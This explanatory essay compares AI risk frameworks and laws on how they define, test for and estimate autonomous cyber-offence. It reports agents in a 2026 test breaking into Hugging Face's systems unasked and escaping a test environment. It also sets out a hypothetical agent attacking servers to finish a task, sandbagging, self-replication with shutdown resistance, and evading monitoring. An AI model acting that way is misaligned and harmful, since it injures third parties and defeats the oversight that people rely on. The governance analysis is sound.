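# How AI risk-management frameworks define, test for and control dangerous capabilities such as autonomous cyber-offence

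## The frameworks and the terms they use

An AI risk-management framework is a written procedure for finding out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and deciding what to do about it. The frameworks that deal with the most severe harms concern general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can take on many kinds of task, including tasks their developers never planned for. Developers therefore often learn what a model can do only by testing it. The tests may reveal a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do that could cause or enable severe harm, whether or not a person directs it.

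One such capability is autonomous cyber-offence, in which a model finds and exploits security flaws, or carries out an attack, without human guidance at each step. This was still a forecast when the first frameworks appeared in 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two levels on the company's scale.

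Governments, standards bodies, academics and AI developers have all written frameworks, and they borrow a good deal from one another. The frameworks differ most in whether they are binding. Most are voluntary, but a few carry fines for non-compliance. Even the best-known company frameworks are voluntary, and some of the companies meet their legal duties through other, lesser-known documents.

### Standards and guidance

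The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses any kind of AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities. Map means identifying the risks of a system in the setting where people will use it, and Measure means testing and rating the system against those risks. Manage means deciding which risks to tackle first and whether to avoid, reduce or accept each one.

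In 2023, ISO and IEC jointly issued two international standards on managing AI. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The certificate shows that the company has procedures and follows them, but it is not a finding about any particular model. Both standards are voluntary. A company that ignores them can't be certified and may lose customers who want a certificate, but it faces no other penalty.

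These general documents leave many questions unanswered for a developer whose model might help someone attack a power grid. NIST added more specific guidance in July 2024 with its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1 (a "profile" is a version of the framework fitted to one kind of technology or use). Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more specific profile for developers of the largest, most advanced models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Version 1.1, published in January 2025, arranges its guidance under the four NIST functions and sets out nine high-priority steps as the minimum expected of anyone who uses the profile. It lists AI agents (systems that plan and act through software tools over many steps) as an issue for later editions, and Barrett and colleagues' centre published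 a separate profile for agents in February 2026. Both Berkeley profiles are academic publications that no one can enforce.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered NIST AI 800-1, has a narrower subject, the deliberate misuse of a model to harm public safety or national security. (A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model, and "dual-use" means useful for harm as well as good.) Its advice is mainly for the company that first develops a model, with shorter advice for cloud providers, hosting platforms, app makers and others further down the supply chain. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, which added an appendix on cyber misuse and put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments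 until 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft takes its definition of a dual-use model from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the text. It is best read as a careful proposal from a government agency rather than settled policy.

### Laws, and a code tied to one

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Developers must meet the duties but can show compliance without signing the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's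 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

A signatory commits to write a Safety and Security Framework, to judge each model against defined risk tiers before going ahead, and to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no means of enforcement for the first year. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

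California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failure to follow the published framework. Developers must also describe how they draw on national and international standards, which gives the NIST and ISO texts some indirect weight. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

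*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as among the foundations of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Five of the nine versions date from 2026, so it matters which one a commentator means. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states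 that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to address laws that require something more or different.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names the three areas OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and the two levels, High and Critical, at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the document OpenAI designates for legal purposes, both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as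 the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It does not appear to have published a new version, and it was still applying the framework's Critical threshold when it released Astra about two weeks later.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law. A promise made only in the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore probably harder to enforce than the same promise in an SB 53 framework. The difference is small for cyber-offence at OpenAI, because the top cyber tier in its SB 53 framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word.

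Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, which is also voluntary, in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework has no legal force in China or elsewhere. It differs from the American company frameworks in that the testing published alongside it covers other developers' models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates thirteen models, including systems from Alibaba, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Version 1.5 of the paper, published in February 2026, updates the laboratory's results on cyber-offence and four other risks.

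### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning one into reliable control of a machine can take a lot of work and requires a different skill from finding it. A model may therefore be good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at exploiting them.

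A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it, so they have had zero days to repair it. Known flaws are also dangerous because many owners are slow to install repairs, but defenders can at least look for them. A hardened target is a system protected well enough that common attacks fail.

A single flaw is seldom enough to compromise a hardened target, so attackers combine several into an exploit chain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two chains that the model built during expert-led tests. The first started when a well-protected browser opened an HTML file, escaped the sandbox that isolates untrusted pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the computer itself. The second used several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to "root", the account with full control of the machine.

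An attack chain, also called a kill chain, is the whole operation of scouting a target, getting in, moving from one machine to the next, and stealing data or shutting down a plant. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal. The browser and operating-system results are evidence for the exploit condition, but they do not show a completed attack on an organisation.

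### Helping an attacker and acting alone

Liu and colleagues, citing Google, distinguish two ways a model can increase the danger of cyber-attack. The first is uplift, where a person runs the attack and the model supplies skill they lack or saves them time. More people can then attempt attacks, and existing attackers work faster. The second is autonomy, where the model is the main operator and runs the attack from scouting to final objective. Skilled human labour then no longer limits the number of attacks, and one person could in principle start a great many at once.

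The distinction between uplift and autonomy is useful, but the two can overlap. The middle cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and one form it lists is automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, which is uplift through autonomy. Even Liu and colleagues use "autonomous" in two senses. Their account of the risk extends to the attacker's final objective, while the definition used for their experiments has an "autonomous cyber attack" end once the model has produced a functional exploit. A claim that a model can "attack autonomously" could therefore cover the whole attack chain or leave out most of it.

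It can also be unclear who wants the attack. A model that works without guidance at each step may still be carrying out a criminal's instructions, or it may be doing something nobody asked for. OpenAI treats malicious use by people and unauthorised actions by the model as two pathways that need separate safeguards. The second has already happened. In a summer 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, agents working on a cyber test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems.

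The frameworks differ in which pathways they cover. The NIST draft covers deliberate misuse and expressly excludes accidental harm to public safety, so an event like the Hugging Face one falls outside it unless someone intended the harm. Barrett and colleagues cover both high-impact misuse for cyber weapons and loss of control over an AI system, which they list as separate sources of severe harm. OpenAI's governance framework also has separate sets of tiers for cyber-offence and loss of control, and describes the loss-of-control tiers as still largely exploratory.

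### The order of work

Although the frameworks differ in standing, a developer follows much the same steps under each. The developer names the capability that could be dangerous, describes how it would lead to harm, sets a threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt), tests the model, adds safeguards, and decides whether to go ahead. The table shows where each step appears in three of the documents. In the table, "red-teaming" means having testers attack or misuse a system as an adversary would.

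| Step | Barrett and colleagues | NIST AI 800-1 draft | EU Code, after artificialintelligenceact.eu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capability | Map 1.1: foreseeable uses and misuses | Objective 1: identify potential misuse risk | Measure 2.1: identify systemic risks |
| Describe the threat | Map 5.1: paths to severe or catastrophic impact | Also objective 1 | Measures 2.2 and 3.3: risk scenarios and modelling |
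| Set a threshold | Map 1.5: risk-tolerance thresholds | Objective 2: plan to manage misuse risk | Measure 4.1: risk tiers |
| Test | Measure 1.1: red-teaming and adversarial testing | Objective 4: measure misuse risk | Measure 3.2: model evaluations |
| Add safeguards | Manage 1.3: risk-reduction controls | Objectives 3 and 5: protect the model from unauthorised access; mitigate before deployment | Commitment 5: safety mitigations |
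| Decide | Manage 1.1: go/no-go decisions | No separate objective | Measure 4.2: proceed only if risk is acceptable |

The sequence repeats. NIST calls the process iterative and adds two objectives for the period around and after release: monitoring for misuse and disclosing how the developer manages it. Under the EU Code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and start the assessment again. It must also repeat the assessment when the grounds for accepting a risk no longer hold.

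Anthropic's current policy departs from this pattern. It still names capability thresholds, but Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one, or which safeguards will then be enough. Instead of fixed tests and safeguards, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. This leaves room for methods to improve, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

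## Deciding which capabilities count as dangerous

A developer can't test for every harm a general-purpose model might do, so each framework has to narrow the search. Some use a fixed list of dangers that every developer works through. Others set conditions for counting a capability as dangerous, which a developer applies to any capability that looks worrying. Most of the government documents use lists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses conditions, and the EU Code combines a list of four risks with a procedure for finding more.

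Cyber-offence is on every list and passes OpenAI's test, but the wording differs so much that an attack central to one document's definition can fall outside another's.

### The cyber entry in each document

| Document | Core of the cyber entry | Limits on size or kind |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, as quoted in the NIST AI 800-1 draft | Offensive operations through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | "Powerful" operations, a wide range of targets, a model with at least tens of billions of parameters |
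| NIST AI 600-1 | Lower barriers to hacking, malware, phishing and other attacks | None |
| EU Code | Enabling cyber-attacks, including on critical systems | Large-scale and sophisticated attacks |
| Barrett and colleagues | Help with the spread of cyber weapons (Map 1.1); misuse for cyber weapons (Map 5.1) | High-impact misuse, under Map 5.1 |
| SB 53 | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
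| RAISE Act, as first passed | Conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ability to help build tools and carry out operations for cyber-defence and cyber-offence | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

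NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, has the loosest wording. One of its twelve risks, "information security", covers anything that makes hacking or phishing easier, so it includes a model that only writes convincing scam emails. It also covers attacks on the AI system itself, such as theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are a different problem from what the model can do to others. The profile is meant for any organisation that uses generative AI, and most of them have more reason to worry about fraud than about a blackout.

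The EU Code sets a higher bar. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text, lists cyber offence as one of four "specified systemic risks", alongside loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. A model poses the cyber risk if it enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by making them possible for less skilled people or by making them more damaging. The Code's examples range from automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation to operational use and attack scaling. OpenAI copied the entry almost word for word into its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it publishes for California.

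Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier for non-experts to obtain, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

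A model also meets the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. Developers train models to refuse hacking requests, but further training can sometimes undo those refusals. The order also stated that such safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. In its draft on misuse, NIST applied the definition to lesser harms too, including sexual images of real people generated without their consent.

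Barrett and colleagues include helping to spread cyber weapons among their examples of the foreseeable misuses that a developer writes down under Map 1.1. Under Map 5.1, they also list cyber weapons among the possible causes of severe harm, along with loss of control and "dangerous emergent behaviors" (behaviour that nobody designed or expected).

### The harm figures in the state laws

California's SB 53 defines danger by the damage and by how the model contributed to it. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model's part in the incident must also take one of these forms:

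- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers helping a person make a weapon but has no matching clause for helping a hacker. If a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws and write exploits while its own members steer the attack, the damage could exceed $1 billion without counting as a catastrophic risk under the law. The definition also doesn't specify how much supervision is "meaningful". A court might have to decide whether setting a goal and checking the results a day later is enough.

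In its governance framework, OpenAI summarises the statute's thresholds as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The statute also counts serious injuries, so an attack on a hospital network that seriously injured sixty patients but killed none would meet the statute's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's summary. The summary could still cover such a case, because OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including".

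New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold for human casualties at 100 people. It did not name cyberattacks but covered them through a clause on models that act with no meaningful human intervention and do something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after agreeing amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53, so SB 53's figures are more likely to apply when the Act takes effect.

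### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company says it based these five criteria partly on Meta's framework.

A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. Cyber-offence fits both criteria well, because it is easy to describe how a working exploit could make a power grid fail, and testers can check whether an exploit works by running it on a test machine.

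OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high on purpose, to keep attention on the worst risks, and says its other safety work deals with smaller ones. Its dollar threshold is more than a hundred times the $1 billion in California's SB 53. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine through companies around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate, which is ten times SB 53's threshold but a small fraction of OpenAI's.

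A harm is net new if frontier AI makes it possible at a scale, at a cost or for a kind of attacker that existing tools do not allow. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a capability does not stop being net new because rival models have it too. Cyber-offence qualifies even though states have run damaging cyber operations for years, because it would be new for a small group to be able to do the same.

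The last criterion requires that people feel the harm at once, or that it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. A blackout meets this criterion, but a slow decline in public trust probably does not.

OpenAI's criteria have already led it to drop persuasion, which it tracked as a risk in the first version of the Preparedness Framework but not in the second. The company said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, and it left the rest to its usage rules and misuse investigations. However, the EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and signatories can't use their own criteria to remove a listed risk. OpenAI therefore covers manipulation again in its governance framework, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires risk tiers for all four listed risks. OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation, though the fuller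 version that goes to the AI Office may include them.

The best argument for a list of dangerous capabilities is that a developer applies the alternative, an inclusion test, to its own products. OpenAI says it "may decide" to monitor a capability that it finds to be a real risk. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and outside experts contribute "where appropriate". The company may well judge honestly, but outsiders have little basis for holding it to account. However, a list can include only the dangers its writers know about at the time.

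The measurability criterion is the hardest to defend, because a danger is no smaller when the tests for it are poor. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to keep tracking an important risk even if nobody can measure it yet. Still, a company that promises to act when a model passes some level of ability needs a way to tell when that has happened.

### Why OpenAI does not track autonomy

To address that problem, OpenAI has a second group, the Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI measures the Tracked Categories at every deployment the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For Research Categories, it commits to working on threat models and better measurements, and to publishing summaries where feasible.

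This second group includes nuclear and radiological capability, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI can't fully study it. It also includes sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test from how it would in real use, and long-range autonomy, which is part of what makes autonomous cyber-offence dangerous. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to complete a serious attack, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. This includes tricking people if the attack requires it.

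The first version of OpenAI's framework had a tracked category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI split up in April 2025. AI self-improvement stayed among the Tracked Categories, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown) moved to the Research Categories. OpenAI said the threat models for these two capabilities were not mature enough to track them, but that they might qualify later.

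Autonomy still counts in the cyber category, because OpenAI's top cyber level describes work done without human intervention. But long-range autonomy has no level of its own that triggers safeguards. It matters only once a model reaches the High or Critical level in a Tracked Category. OpenAI then requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts in ways nobody intended. On a literal reading, a model that could work alone for weeks but had only moderate hacking skill would not need that report on cyber grounds.

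OpenAI warned in the 2025 cyber entry that a model with both abilities could get past sandboxing or monitoring and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Agents escaped a test environment in much this way in summer 2026, but OpenAI has not changed its list of Tracked Categories since. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has the same three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

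### How the EU Code looks beyond its list

A signatory to the EU Code must assess the four specified risks for every model the Code covers, and Measure 2.1 requires it to look for others. The signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides which are systemic.

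To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses and people who use the model. A risk is more likely to be judged systemic if, for example, it develops quickly, its harm is difficult to reverse, or a few people could do damage out of proportion to their number, but none of these features is required. OpenAI's last criterion is similar, but a harm that is both slow and reversible cannot meet it.

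The Code divides the sources of risk into three lists. The first has fourteen capabilities, starting with offensive cyber capabilities. The second has ten propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. The third has thirteen affordances and other features of the model's situation, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

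It is useful to assess a model's capabilities, tendencies and access separately, because a risk can come from the combination. Strong hacking skill may be tolerable in a model that keeps to its task and has no internet connection, but it is far more dangerous if the model tends to ignore the limits of its task and has a live connection. OpenAI's framework covers tendencies in less detail. It defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards in terms of "ability and propensity", but long-range autonomy in terms of ability only.

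The Code also requires a signatory to identify a risk first and then define measurable tiers for it. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four the Code specifies, the signatory can use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so a danger that is hard to test for stays within the process.

The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models is a weak point in the procedure. The frontier moves, whereas OpenAI's example of a baseline is fixed at 2021. As an ability spreads to cheaper models, a developer could argue that the danger is no longer specific to the frontier and so no longer systemic. The experts who chaired the drafting might accept some version of that argument. In a statement that Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be subject to these duties, and urged the Commission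 to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier. The argument is harder to make about cyber offence because the Code names it.

### One coding agent under each definition

Suppose a developer releases a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software for its users. In the zero-day request, a user asks the agent to examine a widely used program, and it finds a zero-day. In the ordered intrusion, a user tells the agent to break into a named company and copy its customer database, which the agent does by itself. In the unasked attack, a user sets the agent an ordinary programming task, and it breaks into another company's servers because something stored there would help it finish. The table is based on the assumption that each case could cause harm on the scale the document requires, so only the kind of conduct matters.

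| Document | Zero-day request | Ordered intrusion | Unasked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 draft | Covered where a malicious user could exploit the ability | Covered | Not covered |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Covered | Covered | No entry clearly fits |
| EU Code | Covered as cyber offence | Covered as cyber offence | Covered as loss of control |
| Barrett and colleagues | Covered as foreseeable misuse | Covered as foreseeable misuse | Covered as loss of control |
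| SB 53 | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered as a tracked capability | Covered as a tracked capability | Covered in part: hacking skill is tracked, long-range autonomy is not |

A maintainer who wants to repair the program and a thief who wants to break into it could send the agent the same zero-day request. None of the documents treats the maintainer's request as a harm. OpenAI's category avoids this ambiguity by describing what the model can do for both defence and offence, so the result is evidence about the model regardless of who made the request. NIST holds that misuse risk depends on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors as well as on the model.

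A developer following the NIST draft starts with the people who might want to do harm and works out what the model would add to their efforts. This works when someone orders the model to break into a system, because that person is the obvious wrongdoer. It fails when the model attacks without being asked. Here the user wanted a piece of software and the developer wanted a safe product, so the analysis has no malicious person to start from and misses the break-in.

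The omission is odder because the draft lists evading human control through deception among the abilities that can make a model "dual-use". A model can therefore fall within the draft's scope because of a danger that the draft then leaves aside. However, NIST also tells developers to manage other risks and refers them to its general framework, so it is leaving such attacks to that framework rather than dismissing them.

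A developer that thinks only about misuse is also likely to choose safeguards that depend on the user, such as refusing harmful requests, vetting customers and closing abusive accounts. None of these would stop an agent from doing harm when its user had asked for something harmless. OpenAI's safeguards for a misaligned model, such as restricting its permissions and overseeing its actions, do not depend on the user.

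Real events can be less clear-cut than the example. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff had asked for hacking by giving the agents a cyber test with reduced safeguards. But according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

SB 53 has the opposite gap from the NIST draft. It covers the unasked attack, which is a cyberattack without human oversight and may also count as evading the user's control. It probably covers the ordered intrusion if the user gave the order and then left the model unsupervised. It doesn't cover the zero-day request, because the model only helps and a person decides what to do with the flaw. The original RAISE text was similar, although it mentioned aiding and abetting a crime, which might have covered some kinds of help. The gap in SB 53 matters less for OpenAI, because the framework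 it publishes under that law uses the EU's cyber entry, which includes help to human attackers. A developer that based its framework on California's definition alone could leave out such help.

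## Describing the threat and estimating the added risk

Once a developer accepts that cyber-offence is a dangerous capability, it has to work out who would misuse its model, how, and how much more harm they would cause with it than without it. Criminals and spies already break into computers without AI, so the total damage from hacking is a poor measure of the risk a model adds. NIST sets out a procedure for estimating this added harm in Appendix E of its draft on misuse.

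### From attacker to bottleneck

Developers can't predict what each hacker will do, so NIST suggests first sorting attackers into groups that behave alike, by motive and sophistication. State-backed hackers may want secrets or sabotage, while criminals want money from ransoms or stolen designs. Some groups use zero-days and build their own tools, while others break in by simple methods and use off-the-shelf software. NIST also mentions brokers who sell zero-days or access to a victim's network, "hacktivists" with a political cause, and individuals who just want to do damage.

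The developer then picks scenarios in which these groups could do serious harm, such as shutting down critical infrastructure or stealing intellectual property on a large scale. Past attacks are a good source of scenarios. Several of the most costly were worms, programs that spread from one machine to the next by themselves, so the developer should include a separate scenario for a model that might help someone write one. But many of the scenarios NIST has in mind are more ordinary, and involve a large increase in kinds of attack that already happen.

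Next, the developer uses defenders' existing catalogues of attack methods to break the attack into stages, and looks for the bottleneck. Suppose a ransomware gang can easily buy stolen passwords, but only one member knows how to get from the first machine they break into to the server that holds the backups, a step known as lateral movement. A model that can do that member's job might let the gang attack many more victims, while one that writes better phishing emails would hardly help. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also gives lateral movement as an example of a possible bottleneck.

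Some bottlenecks are economic. Expert hackers leave some targets alone because the likely takings would not pay for their time, and cheap automation could make those targets worth attacking.

The developer also needs to describe the capability precisely, because "finding vulnerabilities" covers tasks of very different difficulty. Many websites have simple flaws that let visitors run their own commands on the database. Flaws in a firewall or an operating system are much harder to find, and usually matter more.

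Finally, the developer asks how reliable the model would have to be. An attacker debugging an exploit on their own computer can let the model fail hundreds of times, but against a closely watched server, the first failure may alert the defenders. A model that reports suspected flaws for a person to check also needs to be accurate, or the false alarms will use up the time it saves. The same test score can therefore be good enough for one scenario but not for another. NIST also asks which defences the model would meet, and whether it could adapt to them.

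A finished scenario for the ransomware gang, specific enough to test, might be that criminals with ordinary tools use the model to move through hospital networks without a skilled operator and can tolerate several failed attempts per hospital.

### Automation, attainment and accessibility

NIST describes three ways in which a model could increase the harm from a type of attack:

- **Automation** lets each attacker make more attempts, because the model takes over slow work such as researching a target or adapting malware to it.
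- **Attainment** makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Zero-days are expensive, for example, and a model that found them cheaply would put them within reach of more groups.
- **Accessibility** brings in new attackers. A model that could coach a beginner through every phase of an attack would do this.

To calculate the added risk, the developer first estimates the baseline, which is the harm this type of attack does now. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that used to take ten hours now takes eight, so the attacker can make five attempts in a 40-hour week instead of four, an increase of 25%. If everything else stays the same, harm also rises by 25%, and that increase is the risk the model adds. For a type of attack that costs $1 billion a year, it would be $250 million a year.

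The table extends the example to all three routes. Only the first row comes from NIST, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Effect of the model | Multiplier | Harm so far, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Automation: 25% more attempts per attacker | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Attainment: success rate up by a fifth | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Accessibility: 50% more attackers | 1.5 | 2.25 |

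The added risk is now 1.25 times the baseline. A developer who added up the separate effects would get only 0.95 (0.25 + 0.2 + 0.5). The other 0.3 comes from the effects acting together, since the new attackers also make more attempts and succeed more often. Looking at capabilities one at a time can therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

### Why simple multiplication fails

NIST warns that the real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Attackers probably go for the easiest targets first, so each extra target may be harder to break into. Newcomers may also be less skilled. If the new attackers in the example succeed half as often as the old ones, the total falls from 2.25 to about 1.88 times the baseline. If defenders then respond by stopping a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded, it falls to 1.5. Together, these two corrections reduce the added risk from 1.25 times the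 baseline to 0.5.

Other corrections raise the estimate. Cheaper attacks may attract more criminals as well as allow each one to make more attempts. Autonomy could matter even more, because the supply of human attackers would no longer limit the number of attacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn that scaling up today's number of attacks by a modest fraction could then underestimate the risk.

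The factors also tend to be correlated. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, but most current risk models treat such abilities as independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Correcting for this is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten.

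The baseline is also uncertain. NIST advises including indirect losses, such as lost sales during downtime, and the cost of defences. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A developer who used the FBI figure instead would get a risk estimate about thirty times smaller for the same model. Jackson and colleagues expect that as hackers make AI part of their normal work, it will become harder to estimate what attacks would have cost without it.

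Scaling up a baseline does not work for rare disasters, because if nobody has ever carried out a certain kind of attack, the baseline is zero and so is any multiple of it. NIST's alternative is to multiply the event's impact by the increase in its likelihood. Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost $100 billion, and a model raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The added risk is 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million a year.

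This calculation gives a usable number, but it hides the rare, very large loss that people fear. The loss would be zero in almost every year and $100 billion in a very bad one. A company or government might reasonably worry more about that than about losing a steady $200 million a year to petty fraud, so it makes sense to report the probability and size of the loss separately, as well as their product.

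### What the EU Code and the Berkeley profile require

NIST's procedure is optional and comes from a draft. Under the EU Code, a signatory has to develop scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies, model how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The Code leaves the form of the estimate open, so a signatory can give a range of probabilities and losses or just a rating such as "moderate".

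The Code does require "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it doesn't define them and that experts have not agreed on what they are. This makes the requirement difficult to enforce for now. A regulator could object to an assessment with no scenarios, but would find it harder to show that a careful verbal rating falls short of an undefined standard. The Code also has a recital on the precautionary principle, which, in the text the Future of Life Institute publishes, directs signatories to consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks, particularly if the evidence does not yet allow a complete assessment.

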